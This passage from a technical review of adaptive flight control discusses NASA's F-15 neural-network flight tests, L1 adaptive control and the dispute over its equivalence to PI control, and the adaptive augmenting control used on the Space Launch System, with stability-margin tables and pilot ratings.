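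Two test pilots flew in close formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (best) to 10. Ratings below 4 count as Level 1. For precise tracking with no failure, both pilots gave the aircraft a 2. With the left stabilator frozen, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes report these ratings for the same task:

| Distance from trim | Pilot | Adaptation off | Adaptation on |
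|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | A | 5, later 3 | 3 |
| 0 degrees | B | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees | A | 3 | 2 |
| 2 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees | A | 3 | 3 |
| 4 degrees | B | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Pilot A's two ratings without adaptation show how easily such a test could mislead. On the first attempt, the pilot complained of unpredictable pitch and gave a 5, and testing stopped before anyone could try the network. On a later date, still without adaptation, the pilot gave a better rating of 3. If the team had compared the first rating with the later one given with adaptation on, they would have credited the network with an improvement that came from practice.

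The 7s came from pilot-induced oscillations in roll, in which a pilot's corrections are out of step with the aircraft's motion and sustain it. Scripted stick movements cannot reproduce this, because a script does not react to the aircraft. To find the cause, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes put the final weights from each flight into a linear model and changed them one at a time. A weight that fed roll commands into the pitch axis had reached 0.33. It reduced the unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response, which fell off sharply above 4 to 5 radians per second. Setting it to zero corrected the roll response but brought back the unwanted pitching. Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 also corrected the roll response, with no apparent drawback.

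A dead zone had kept the network from making that change. Formation flying consists mostly of pitch corrections, and even during the roll oscillation the roll errors stayed below the dead zone's threshold. The pilots had also unconsciously started moving the stick diagonally to cancel the roll, which made learning harder because the pitch and roll signals then rose and fell together.

The adaptation helped in some cases. With the stabilator 2 degrees from trim, Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish and no longer noticed the coupling. Both remarks are consistent with the flight data, in which the pitch response peaked at about 3 radians per second, up from 2.1, and the unwanted roll near that frequency fell by about 30%.

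The large difference between the pilots is the most troubling result for a certifier. With the same failure and the same software, one pilot rated the handling a 2 and the other rated it a 7 in roll. The weights depended partly on how each pilot had flown, so a test program would have to cover flying styles as well as failures. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes acknowledge that the system's behavior "was not always consistent".

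### A destabilized pitch axis

The second experiment imitated damage that makes the aircraft less stable by changing a multiplier on the canards' response to the angle of attack. The multiplier was normally 1, and more negative values were more destabilizing. The aircraft proved more stable than the aerodynamic model had predicted, so NASA changed the software to allow larger simulated failures. With the multiplier at −1.75 and no adaptation, the aircraft was barely stable.

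Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, calculated the stability margins from stick movements that the pilots made at steadily increasing frequency. The danger in this loop is too little gain, so the gain margin is the factor by which the gain could fall before the aircraft became unstable.

| Canard multiplier | Gain margin, off | Gain margin, on | Phase margin, off | Phase margin, on |
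|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 47° | 47° |
| −1.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 | 41° | 47° |
| −1.25 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 28° | 41° |
| −1.5 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 17° | 46° |
| −1.75 | 1.1 | not flown | 12° | not flown |

The project's strongest result was that adaptation kept the margins close to those of the mildest failure even as the failure got worse. Without it, they shrank steadily. Adaptation also brought the pitch response closer to the reference model's, though a pilot could still tell the two apart.

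The time-delay margin, calculated from the same measurements, improved less. At −1.5, adaptation raised it from about 0.15 to 0.21 seconds. For the two mildest failures, adaptation lowered the margin from about 0.24 seconds to between 0.20 and 0.21, because the higher loop gain made the loop respond at higher frequencies, where a given delay causes more phase lag.

All these margins describe a controller whose weights are fixed at their average values during the measurement. In flight the weights kept changing, especially after the larger failures. When a pilot repeated the frequency sweep at −1.5 without resetting the network, one weight reached its limit and the loop gain rose further. The aircraft then matched the reference model better, but it had less margin at high frequencies and a resonance was beginning to appear at about 15 radians per second. Bosworth warns that continued adaptation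 could eventually make the aircraft's structure vibrate. The one-gain aircraft also tracked better as it approached instability.

Nothing in the adaptive law measured the stability margin, so the network would respond to a shrinking margin only after oscillations began. Bosworth suggests feeding a measurement of the margin into the adaptation. Another suggestion is to adapt the reference model as well, so that a damaged aircraft does not have to match the response of a healthy one.

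### How far seven failures go

The two flight reports give detailed results with adaptation for seven failures, three with the stabilator and four with the canards. A few tests can expose a design fault, as the roll oscillation shows. They can also show that a method works for a particular kind of failure, and the pitch margins are good evidence of that.

Tests of seven failures cannot establish how often the controller would fail after real damage. The controller had trouble with two of them, and the sample was far from random, because the engineers chose the failures in advance and tuned the limiter for them. The three stabilator positions also gave almost the same response to small commands, so they were close to being one failure tested three times. Even if the seven had been a random sample of the damage an F-15 might suffer, and the controller had handled them all well, the results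 would be consistent with a controller failure rate of up to 35% at the 95% confidence level.

In the 2006 flights, NASA tested adaptation at only one of two planned flight conditions, Mach 0.75 at 20,000 feet. The failures it tested also did not represent how real damage can change lift, weight distribution and hydraulic pressure at once.

### The redesigned network

NASA tried to stop the roll oscillation with a revised network, called generation 2a. In *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues found a more basic fault in the old network than the size of the dead zones. One of its inputs included the output of the ordinary feedback controller, which is computed from the tracking error, as is the learning signal z. In the simplest case, the controller's output and z are both proportional to the error e, so the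 weight changes at a rate proportional to e² and always in the same direction. Rohrs's gains drifted for much the same reason.

Delay made this worse because signals took 50 to 63 milliseconds to pass between the network and the flight computer, so some error remained whatever the network did. The weight kept growing, which raised the loop gain until the aircraft oscillated. The oscillation added to the error, which made the weight grow even faster. Larger dead zones had been a way to contain this growth, but each weight had its own dead zone, so some weights adapted while others in the same axis did not change. Burken and colleagues could have retuned the dead zones with further tests, but they did not want to design around one specific failure.

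The revised network no longer used the feedback controller's output. Its roll inputs now included the roll rate and the desired acceleration, the two signals in the simple example of halved effectiveness. The team replaced the separate dead zones with one per axis, with the roll threshold set at a roll-rate error of 2 degrees per second, and based the yaw learning on sideslip. They also normalized the learning rate and made the weights decay slightly at every step, both remedies from the 1980s. The decay is a form of leakage, so it could cause bursting, which short test maneuvers are unlikely to reveal.

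The pilots banked the aircraft from side to side with the left stabilator frozen at trim. The largest roll-rate error was about 14 degrees per second without adaptation, about the same or worse with the old network, and 7 with the new one. The average rating for precise formation flying was 4 without adaptation, 5 with the old network and 3 with the new one.

The tracking errors are more convincing than the ratings, and Burken and colleagues say that a definitive rating would need more data. The average of 4 without adaptation matches the three ratings in the earlier report (5, 3 and 4), and the average of 5 matches Pilot A's 3 and Pilot B's 7 for roll. If those are the ratings behind the averages, the average without adaptation includes Pilot A's unpracticed first attempt. Excluding that attempt would lower the average to 3.5 and reduce the new network's advantage over no adaptation to half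 a point.

Larson and colleagues fed the recorded stick, pedal and throttle movements from one flight of the new network into the simulator, which reproduced the aircraft's motion very closely. The network's outputs also matched well, except for a very small signal in yaw. The close match supports the model of the aircraft and controller, but a simulation that replays recorded inputs cannot predict how a pilot would react to a change in the network.

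The redesign did not entirely stop the weights from drifting. In simulator tests with no failure, four of the yaw weights kept growing throughout each run, but they stayed small, and disengaging the network caused only a minor disturbance.

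## L1 adaptive control: design, flight tests and dispute

In the adaptive controllers described so far, faster adaptation corrects errors sooner but also brings the loop closer to oscillation. In the 2000s Chengyu Cao and Naira Hovakimyan proposed L1 adaptive control, which was meant to remove this conflict. It estimates unknown effects as fast as the computer allows, but acts on the estimate only through a filter that blocks rapid changes. *L1 Adaptive Control for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hovakimyan, Cao and colleagues, 2011) sets out the theory and reports flight results from a small NASA model of an airliner. Other control theorists objected that the filter and the fast estimator together amount to an ordinary linear controller.

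### A predictor, an estimator and a filter

Suppose the designer wants an aircraft's roll rate x to follow x' = −x + r, where r is the pilot's command. The real aircraft obeys

x' = −x + u + s

where u is the control and s is everything the designer does not know, such as gusts and errors in the model. If the controller knew s, it could set u = r − s and get exactly the desired response.

To estimate s, the computer runs a state predictor, which is a simulated aircraft with its own roll rate x̂:

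x̂' = −x̂ + u + ŝ

Here ŝ is the current estimate of s. A reference model receives only the pilot's command, but the predictor receives the same control signal as the aircraft. If both start from the same state, they can move apart only because ŝ is wrong. The estimator therefore corrects ŝ using the gap between them:

ŝ' = −g(x̂ − x)

As before, g is the speed of adaptation. If the predicted roll is faster than the aircraft's, ŝ is too high and the adaptation lowers it. Projection keeps ŝ within fixed limits.

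The control law is u = r − Cŝ, where C is a low-pass filter, which passes slow changes and blocks fast ones. The simplest is w/(p + w), where p is the Laplace variable (written s in the transfer functions of earlier sections). Multiplying a signal by p gives its rate of change, and dividing by p integrates it. The bandwidth w, in radians per second, is roughly the frequency above which the filter starts to block.

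The predictor is what makes the filter possible. Subtracting the aircraft's equation from the predictor's gives

(x̂ − x)' = −(x̂ − x) + (ŝ − s)

The control u cancels out, so the Lyapunov argument for the estimator holds for any u, including a filtered one. In ordinary model-reference adaptive control, the proof depends on a particular control law, so it no longer holds if the control is filtered. Hovakimyan and colleagues show that the two designs are equivalent without the filter.

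The drawback is that the controller cancels only the slow part of s. Hovakimyan and colleagues consider this a more realistic aim, since no actuator can cancel disturbances at every frequency. More complete versions of the design also estimate how s depends on x and how effective the control surfaces are.

### The norm condition and the guarantees

The L1 norm of a stable linear system is the integral of the absolute value of its response to a unit impulse. It equals the largest possible ratio of peak output to peak input. If the norm is 0.2, an input that never exceeds 1 produces an output that never exceeds 0.2.

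Now let the unknown effect be s = θx, where θ is a constant between −θmax and θmax. If θ is greater than 1, the aircraft diverges when left alone. The filter leaves the part (1 − C)θx uncancelled, and this passes through the roll dynamics 1/(p + 1) and produces more roll. The design is sure to be stable if that path always shrinks the signal:

‖(1 − C)/(p + 1)‖ × θmax < 1

where the bars denote the L1 norm. With w = 10 the norm is 0.155, so the condition holds for any θmax up to 6.46. It is a cautious test, because a direct calculation with perfect estimation shows that the loop is stable for every θ below 11.

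The first guarantee concerns transients, the behaviour before the system settles. The predictor's error never exceeds 2θmax/√g. From this, Hovakimyan and colleagues prove that the aircraft always stays close to what they call the reference system, which is the same aircraft and filter with s known exactly. The bound on the difference is proportional to 1/√g, so adapting four times as fast halves it. The control signal has a similar bound, but their method can prove it only with the filter.

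The aircraft can stay close to the reference system without staying close to the desired response, because disturbances also affect the reference system. With θ = 0, a sudden unit disturbance moves the reference system's roll rate by up to 0.077 when w = 10 and up to 0.134 when w = 5.

The second guarantee concerns the time-delay margin. If θ is 3, the theorem's limit is 0.129 seconds for w = 10 and 0.204 seconds for w = 5. The narrower filter tolerates more delay, but it corrects disturbances less well and lowers the largest θmax that meets the norm condition, from 6.46 to 3.74. The designer makes this trade-off by choosing a linear filter, which engineers know how to do.

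The L1 group's web page *Q&A regarding L1 adaptive control* summarizes the result as arbitrarily fast adaptation with a time-delay margin that stays above zero. The theorem is more limited. It assumes that θ is constant and shows that, for any delay below the limit, some choice of projection bounds and g keeps the signals bounded. The projection bounds depend on how far from equilibrium the aircraft might start.

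Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues say in *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System* that the method also has the advantage of needing no persistent excitation, high-gain feedback or gain scheduling. They argue that it could make adaptive controllers easier to certify.

### What fast estimation leaves

The scalar case shows what happens when g is very large. The estimate ŝ then equals s, which the aircraft's equation gives as px + x − u. Substituting this into the control law gives

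u = r − C(px + x − u)

With C = w/(p + w), solving for u gives

u = (1 + w/p)r − w(1 + 1/p)x

or, written with an integral,

u = r − wx + w∫(r − x)dt

This is proportional-integral (PI) control, one of the most widely used methods in industry. It responds to the current roll rate and the accumulated error. Both gains equal w, which the designer fixed in advance. The estimate no longer appears in the equation, and nothing in the controller changes with the aircraft.

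The stability margins are easy to calculate in this case. For comparison, model-reference adaptive control of the same plant, with only s to estimate, becomes an integral controller with gain g.

| Controller | Phase margin | Time-delay margin | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-reference, g = 10 | 18° | 0.10 s | unlimited |
| Model-reference, g = 1,000 | 1.8° | 0.001 s | unlimited |
| L1, w = 10, g very large | 90° | 0.157 s | 1.1 |
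| PI, w = 10 | 90° | 0.157 s | unlimited |

The first three rows support the L1 group's main argument. Fast adaptation nearly eliminates the conventional controller's delay margin, but the L1 controller keeps its margin. The last row supports the critics, since the PI controller does at least as well on every measure.

The gain margin of 1.1 means that the loop becomes unstable if the control surfaces are more than 10% more effective than the predictor assumes. The estimator treats the extra effect as a disturbance and responds with a fast oscillation. As g grows, the margin approaches (1 + w)/w, so a wider filter reduces it. Hovakimyan and colleagues report a limit of 6.02 decibels, a factor of 2, which matches the formula for w = 1. They also warn that the limiting linear controller cannot be used to find this margin. The problem is specific to this simple estimator, and versions that estimate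 control effectiveness are meant to handle such errors.

### The Rohrs benchmark on a drone

A team at the US Naval Postgraduate School tested L1 control on a small unmanned aircraft with a problem modeled on the Rohrs counterexamples. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) describes the tests. Hovakimyan and Cao also worked on the paper, as did Rohrs's co-author Lena Valavani.

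The aircraft had a commercial autopilot that followed turn-rate commands. The team added an outer loop that adjusted those commands, using either L1 control or a conventional adaptive controller with four adapted parameters. They tuned both for a time-delay margin of about 0.15 seconds in simulation. Software then passed the measured turn rate through extra dynamics that neither controller's design accounted for. The extra dynamics had a natural frequency of 1.5 radians per second, about the same as the bandwidth of the aircraft and autopilot, and were much slower than the lags in Rohrs's plant. As a result, the aircraft's response lagged its command by 180 degrees at 1.6 radians per second.

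The conventional controller behaved much as Rohrs would have predicted. Its parameters drifted slowly in flight even without the extra dynamics. When the team added them and gave the controller a command that oscillated at 1.6 radians per second, it commanded turn rates above 100 degrees per second. The autopilot's internal limits protected the aircraft. Adding e-modification kept the parameters bounded, but the aircraft then failed to follow even the constant part of the command.

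With L1 control the aircraft stayed stable and followed the constant part. It did not follow the wave, whose frequency was well above the filter's bandwidth of 0.6 radians per second. Tracking worsened gradually as the frequency rose. In a final demonstration the team let the conventional controller go unstable and then switched to L1 control, which stabilized the aircraft in about 1.5 seconds.

This shows that L1 control avoids a failure that conventional adaptation can cause, but the autopilot by itself was also stable with the extra dynamics. The L1 loop avoided the failure partly by doing little at the frequencies where it arose. The PI substitution gives a fixed controller for this aircraft too, with a proportional gain of 0.4 and an integral gain of 0.6. In Dobrokhodov and colleagues' linear model of the aircraft, that controller is also stable with the extra dynamics, but they did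 not fly it.

They also ran a test with the real flight computer connected to a simulated aircraft, in which the left aileron jammed at −6 degrees and later came free.

| Controller | Recovery after the jam | When the aileron came free |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot alone | about 20 s | not reported |
| Conventional adaptive | about 20 s | unstable |
| Conventional with e-modification | about 35 s | recovered in 50 s |
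| L1 | 15 s | recovered in 15 s |

L1 control was the best of the four, with an advantage of about five seconds over the plain autopilot. It also responded similarly to the two changes, which matters for predicting its behavior.

The L1 loop had one notable problem in flight. Turbulence pushed its estimate to the projection limits, and the controller produced small oscillations at roughly one cycle per second for about three seconds. Dobrokhodov and colleagues had set the limits too tightly for that turbulence.

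### NASA's subscale airliner

NASA gave the method a harder test on AirSTAR, a program for flying small jets in conditions too dangerous for full-size ones. The test aircraft was a 5.5% scale model of a twin-engine airliner, with a wingspan of 6.5 feet and a takeoff weight of 54 pounds. Its mass and shape were both scaled, so its motions matched those of a full-size aircraft but happened 4.26 times as fast. A research pilot flew it from a ground station, where the control laws also ran, and a safety pilot could take over with an ordinary radio-control set. The flights took place at Fort Pickett, Virginia, in 2010 and 2011. The L1 group and Irene Gregory of NASA designed the controller and wrote the main reports on it.

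They designed the controller for a single flight condition, 80 knots at 1,000 feet, and used the same filters and adaptation rate everywhere else. But they gave the predictor different target dynamics at high speed and beyond the stall, so the claim that L1 control needs no gain scheduling is a little too strong for this aircraft. *Flight Test of L1 Adaptive Control Law*, by Gregory, Xargay and colleagues, reports that the designers also added roll damping at angles of attack between 11 and 17 degrees for the later flights.

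The delay tests are the best evidence for the theory. In June 2010, engineers added increasing delay to the control signal while the pilot flew figures of eight. The controller tolerated an extra 125 milliseconds, or about 147 milliseconds including the delay already in the system. The designers had chosen the filters to give a margin of at least 125 milliseconds. Before the September flights, they widened the angle-of-attack filter to improve tracking near the stall. Gregory and colleagues report that this cut the tolerable delay from 146 to 116 milliseconds, a reduction consistent with the theory. Designers using Rohrs's adaptive laws had no way to calculate such a trade-off before flight.

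To simulate damage, software used two of the four elevator segments to make the aircraft less stable in pitch, which also halved the pilot's pitch control. It used the spoilers, panels on top of the wings, to reduce roll damping. With stability reduced by 50%, the pilot noticed no difference. At 75%, the roll response began to overshoot. At 100%, where the aircraft had no natural stability left, it stayed under control but its roll rate oscillated by 20 degrees per second either way. At 125%, the June version of the controller could not keep the aircraft under control.

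In September the pilot flew simulated landings that started to one side of the runway and needed a quick series of turns close to the ground. Gregory and colleagues give these Cooper-Harper ratings, where 10 means loss of control:

| Loss of stability | Without feedback | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 |
| 125% | not given | 7 |

At 100%, the pilot expected a catastrophic landing without feedback, but with L1 control the aircraft landed with moderately poor handling. It also landed safely at 125% with L1 control, though its rating of 7 means the pilot could not achieve adequate performance. However, the ratings appear to come from one pilot and a single rated landing in each condition, and direct control of the surfaces is a weak baseline for an unstable aircraft. Gregory and colleagues say L1 control was among the best controllers tested in the project, but do not give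 the others' ratings.

Xargay and colleagues compared L1 control with a stronger alternative, a fixed-gain controller with proportional and integral terms, but only in a piloted simulation. The pilot had to reach an angle of attack of 8 degrees within a second and hold it. The two controllers performed about equally well on the normal aircraft. With pitch stability reduced by 75%, L1 control still had Level 1 handling, while the pilot gave the fixed-gain controller a rating of 5. With a 100% reduction, L1 control received a 4, and the aircraft was close to uncontrollable with the fixed-gain controller. L1 control clearly did better than this one fixed-gain design, but the pilot had not trained on the tasks and did not repeat them, and Xargay and colleagues call the results preliminary. The comparison also does not show how a fixed linear controller with the same bandwidth as the L1 controller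 would have performed.

### Through the stall

The most striking flights went beyond the stall, where airflow separates from the wing and the aircraft's behavior changes abruptly. Engineers expected this model to lose its roll damping at an angle of attack between 10 and 12 degrees, and to drop one wing suddenly at about 13 degrees.

The pilot had to reach an angle of attack of 18 degrees without banking more than 45 degrees. Hovakimyan and colleagues show three failed attempts, apparently without L1 control, in which the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees per second and exceeded the bank limit. In two attempts with L1 control, the roll rate stayed within 20 degrees per second and the bank angle within 15 degrees. In one of these, the pilot held the angle of attack at 18 degrees for more than seven seconds. The elevators were at their limits for five of those seconds, with no visible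 ill effect. The X-15's gain changer, by contrast, had raised its gain when large commands saturated its electronics.

By May 2011 NASA was using the controller as a research tool. It let the pilot stay longer near the edge of controlled flight while engineers moved the control surfaces in set patterns and measured the aircraft's response. On one flight the pilot slowly raised the angle of attack until the elevators could raise it no further, at about 25 degrees. The nose swung sideways and the aircraft departed from controlled flight, as wind-tunnel data had predicted. It then recovered. No controller could have prevented the departure, because the surfaces no longer had enough authority, but the L1 law remained usable up to the departure and during the recovery.

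In 2015 the US Air Force Test Pilot School flew L1 control with people on board at Edwards Air Force Base. The aircraft was a Learjet operated by the company Calspan, whose computers can make it handle like a worse aircraft. This was a useful intermediate step because safety pilots could switch back to the ordinary controls at any time. The published evaluation, which the controller's designers wrote with members of the test team, reports that when the Learjet was set to handle badly, L1 control brought its response closer to the intended one. Software produced the altered dynamics, as on the F-15, so these flights also provide little evidence about structural damage.

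### Is it adaptive?

Several well-known adaptive control theorists criticized the method in *L1-Adaptive Control* (Ioannou, Annaswamy, Narendra and colleagues, 2014). They described it as standard model-reference adaptive control with a filter inserted at its input and, after analyzing a simple plant, concluded that the filter made both performance and robustness worse. Romeo Ortega, one of these critics, and Elena Panteley also argued that the standard L1 controller converges to a PI controller and performs no better than one. If Ortega and Panteley are right, there is little reason to adapt, because an engineer could build the PI controller directly.

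The L1 group responded that these theoretical claims were plainly wrong and posted a rebuttal of each paper. But in the group's own 2011 article, Hovakimyan and colleagues concede much of the point about linearity. They derive a form of the reference controller that contains none of the unknown quantities, so an engineer could build it. They compare it to a disturbance observer, an established linear method that estimates a disturbance and subtracts it. They also note that the more complicated controller flown on AirSTAR is structurally equivalent to another linear method, internal model control.

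The transient guarantee therefore limits how much adaptation can contribute, and a better guarantee limits it more. It bounds the distance between the L1 controller and a system with a fixed linear controller, and this bound shrinks as adaptation gets faster.

The equations of the flown controllers support a stronger conclusion than the limiting argument. On AirSTAR, the estimator multiplied the latest prediction error by a fixed matrix 600 times a second. For the scalar aircraft, this rule would set ŝ to about −600 times the prediction error. The predictor and filters were also linear, so the whole control law was linear with fixed coefficients, except where the designers scheduled the predictor or added damping. The drone's estimator was also linear while its estimate stayed within the projection limits, and the oscillations in turbulence came from reaching those limits. Both controllers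 updated an estimate, much as a PI controller updates its integral, but unlike the MH-96 and the F-15's network, neither revised its own gains.

Some versions of L1 control are nonlinear, including the one that Hovakimyan and colleagues simulated on Rohrs's plant, which adapts three parameters and multiplies two of them by measured signals. When they commanded steps of 1, 2 and 3, the responses still differed only in size, as a linear system's would. They present this as a sign of predictability, because leakage had produced a different kind of transient for each step. The PI controller that corresponds to their settings has a proportional gain of 2.5 and an integral gain of 7.5. It stabilizes Rohrs's plant with a gain margin of about 4.4, which an engineer can check with a few lines of algebra.

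A related objection concerns the very high adaptation rates. *What is L1 adaptive control*, a conference paper by Jafari, who also co-wrote the 2014 critique, covers numerical oscillation among other topics. A flight computer updates the estimator in steps, and the calculation becomes unstable if the estimator can oscillate too fast for those steps. Dobrokhodov and colleagues say they chose steps of 10 milliseconds to prevent this. But with their published adaptation rate of 30,000, the estimator's natural frequency is 212 radians per second, and the integration method they name is stable at that step size only up to about 173 radians per second. For stability, the adaptation rate would have to be below about 20,000. Either one of the published settings differs from what flew, or the projection limits were containing a numerical instability.

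The critics seem right that the flown controllers behaved well because of a well-chosen linear structure, and that an engineer could have obtained nearly the same behavior without calling the controller adaptive. Whether the filter makes robustness worse, as they claim, depends on which margin is measured and how fast the controller adapts. In the scalar example, the filter reduces the gain margin from unlimited to 1.1 but preserves the delay margin when adaptation is fast. The critics can reply that nobody has to adapt that fast. At g = 10, the conventional controller has two thirds of the L1 controller's delay margin, but the conventional controller's phase margin is only 18 degrees and it would oscillate after every disturbance.

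Researchers still disagree about whether the nonlinear versions perform better than their linear limits on a real aircraft. The drone and AirSTAR flights do not resolve this, because neither program compared an L1 controller in flight with the linear controller it approximates. The linear interpretation mostly helps certifiers, since it allows ordinary margin calculations. But it also means that successful L1 flights are weak evidence for the safety of controllers that actually change their gains.

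### Adding L1 control to learned controllers

Hovakimyan's group has since added L1 loops to quadrotor controllers and to controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. An L1 loop suits these controllers because it can leave the original controller unchanged. The predictor uses a model of the vehicle, which may be learned too. The estimator attributes any difference between prediction and measurement to s, and the loop adds the filtered correction to the learned controller's command. If the vehicle behaves as the model predicts, the correction stays near zero.

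The norm condition still applies, with the model's error in place of θx. In the scalar example with w = 10, the error could grow by at most 6.46 for each unit of change in the roll rate. The drone's design met its condition only for growth rates up to 0.9. For a neural network model, the designer would have to establish such a limit over every state the vehicle might reach, including states missing from the training data. The L1 loop also corrects only errors in predicting the vehicle's motion. If the learned controller steers accurately toward the wrong place, the predicted motion matches the actual motion and the loop makes no correction.

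## Adaptive control on the Space Launch System and guided munitions

Two adaptive controllers have progressed beyond research aircraft. One helps steer NASA's Space Launch System (SLS), the rocket that sends crews toward the Moon. The other is an autopilot that Boeing developed for guided bombs. In both designs, a conventional controller provides most of the control and an adaptive component adjusts its output.

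A rocket steers by swiveling its engines. Like the one-gain aircraft, SLS becomes unstable if its gain is too low or too high. With too much gain, the steering can excite bending in the rocket's structure or sloshing in its fuel.

*Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) traces the adaptive part of the SLS controller to an earlier NASA rocket, Ares I. Engineers worried that the long rocket would bend at frequencies close to those the controller used for steering. Their analysis showed that conventional methods gave adequate margins, but they proposed adding adaptation to protect against errors in their models.

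Such errors had led to the loss of rockets before. A Conestoga broke up in 1995 after its designers misjudged the frequency at which it bent. The controller and the structure drove each other in a limit cycle, which used up the rocket's fixed supply of hydraulic fluid for steering. In 1998 a Delta III also ran out of hydraulic fluid, after a modeling error led to excessive roll commands. VanZwieten and colleagues think an adaptive function like theirs might have prevented both losses. That is plausible for the Conestoga if the function could have reduced the gain enough to stop the oscillation.

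### One multiplier on the total gain

Jeb Orr and Tannen VanZwieten published the first design in 2012 and called it adaptive augmenting control. (Orr later argued that adaptation did not cause the X-15 crash, so that argument came from someone who had designed an adaptive controller.) The conventional controller takes its gains from a schedule and computes a steering command. The adaptive function multiplies that command by a number k, which is normally 1. In simplified form, the update equation is

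k'/c = K_e y_e − K_s y_s − (k − 1)

Here y_e measures how far the rocket's response is from a reference model's, and y_s measures the fast oscillation in the steering command. The constants K_e and K_s weight these two measures, and c sets how quickly k responds.

The software computes y_s by passing the steering command through a high-pass filter, which removes ordinary slow steering, and then turning what remains into a smooth measure of its size. The designers call this part the spectral damper. It responds to bending, to sloshing and to the oscillations that occur when actuators reach their maximum speed.

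If K_e y_e holds steady at 0.6 and there is no oscillation, k settles at 1.6, so the controller responds 60% more strongly. If the error then disappears, k falls back toward 1, reaching about 1.22 after a time of 1/c. If an oscillation holds K_s y_s at 0.3 while the error term is zero, k settles at 0.7.

The last term in the equation is a leak toward a prior guess, one of the 1980s remedies for drift. The guess here is 1, which leaves the conventional controller's gain unchanged, and engineers have already tested that gain. Rohrs's gains drifted because they added up errors indefinitely, whereas the effect of old errors on this multiplier fades. A steady disturbance could still hold the multiplier high, so the designers added a filter that removes constant errors from y_e.

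The multiplier also has fixed upper and lower limits. In the version that NASA adopted in 2012, they were 0.5 and 2, to match the usual guideline that a loop should tolerate its gain being halved or doubled. The version that flew kept both limits as adjustable settings. It also used a second-order filter to smooth changes in k, partly because the multiplier could otherwise oscillate when the adaptation pushed it to a limit.

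### What changed from the X-15

VanZwieten and colleagues say the X-15 and X-20 controllers inspired the spectral damper. The damper differs from the MH-96 mainly in how the gain behaves when there is no oscillation.

| | X-15 (MH-96) | SLS |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in calm flight | rises until the loop oscillates faintly | returns to the scheduled value |
| What raises it | too little oscillation | tracking error |
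| What lowers it | oscillation near the servo loop's natural frequency | fast oscillation in the steering command |
| Stability margin | as small as possible | the conventional controller's margin |

During the 1967 accident, large commands hid the oscillation, and the MH-96 raised its gain to the maximum. In the same situation, the SLS multiplier would rise only if there were also a tracking error. Electrical noise could still trigger a false response in the spectral damper, as it did in the MH-96, but under the 2012 limits it could at most halve the gain.

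Some danger remains. An actuator that cannot keep up causes a large tracking error, and if the oscillation is hidden, the error term will raise the gain when it should fall. The upper limit lets the gain double at most, but even that can matter. On the X-15, half the final gain would have let the tail surfaces nearly keep up with their commands. A limit of 2 is therefore reassuring only if the loop tolerates a doubled gain when its actuators are near their maximum speed.

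### Rocket software on a fighter

In 2013 NASA loaded a prototype of the SLS flight software onto a piloted F/A-18 fighter (VanZwieten, Orr and colleagues, 2014, *Adaptive Augmenting Control Flight Characterization Experiment on an F/A-18*). Before then, the adaptive function was the only part of the SLS autopilot that had never flown.

The F/A-18 is far more agile than SLS, so its flight computer made its pitch errors develop as slowly as the rocket's. The SLS software then controlled the aircraft through 95 simulated rocket ascents. The adaptive function was supposed to change little in ascents where the simulated rocket behaved as expected or nearly so, and to improve the response in those that took the rocket far outside its design limits. VanZwieten and colleagues report that the flights validated the full autopilot, including the adaptive function.

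The tests exposed the algorithm to real sensors and flight conditions, but software simulated the rocket's slow response. *In-Flight Suppression of a Destabilized F/A-18 Structural Mode*, by Wall, VanZwieten and colleagues, describes a further test in which the team deliberately made the controller excite one of the aircraft's own structural vibrations until the loop was unstable. The adaptive function detected the growing oscillation and suppressed it by cutting the gain. This is the best flight evidence for the spectral damper, because the function stopped a real instability of the kind it was built for. But an F/A-18 vibrates much faster than a rocket bends, so the result supports the principle more than the settings for SLS.

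Other runs examined a mode in which an astronaut would steer the rocket by hand. The roll oscillations on the F-15 had shown that a person and an adaptive controller can both adjust to the same error. NASA had also used a full-scale F-18 to fly adaptive controllers meant for damaged aircraft. *Flight Test Approach to Adaptive Control Research*, by Pavlock, Larson and Less, describes that work from the viewpoint of an operations engineer and two test pilots. Those controllers had to suit a pilot throughout the flight, but SLS normally steers itself, so its designers could treat interaction with a pilot as a special case.

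### Testing a function that rarely acts

Engineers usually clear a rocket's controller for flight by calculating its stability margins and by running thousands of simulated launches in which winds, masses and engine performance vary at random (Monte Carlo simulation). Neither method was enough to evaluate the adaptive function. The margin calculations require linear equations, and the function is nonlinear. The simulated launches rarely made it do anything, because the conventional controller could handle all the usual variations alone.

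The SLS adaptive controller is designed to act only in abnormal conditions, so it looks harmless in every normal test, whether or not it would work in an emergency. The SLS program and the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, which carries out independent technical reviews, therefore ran a broader set of analyses from 2014 to 2016. VanZwieten, Hannan and Wall worked on that evaluation.

The team used some of the analyses to check whether the function could do harm. In the simplest, they held the multiplier at its lower and upper limits and calculated the margins in the ordinary way. But a loop that is stable at every constant gain in a range can still become unstable if the gain keeps changing within it. The team therefore also used the circle criterion. A loop that passes this test is stable however the gain varies between two bounds.

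The one-gain aircraft, with its two actuator lags, shows how much stricter this test is. The aircraft is stable at any constant gain between 1 and 16.2. If the gain can vary freely but never drops below 2, the circle criterion guarantees stability only up to about 7.2. A designer who chose a scheduled gain of 4 and a multiplier between 0.5 and 2 would allow gains from 2 to 8, which is well within the constant-gain limits but slightly beyond what the circle criterion guarantees. The loop may still be stable, because the criterion is conservative, but the designer would need another argument or tighter limits.

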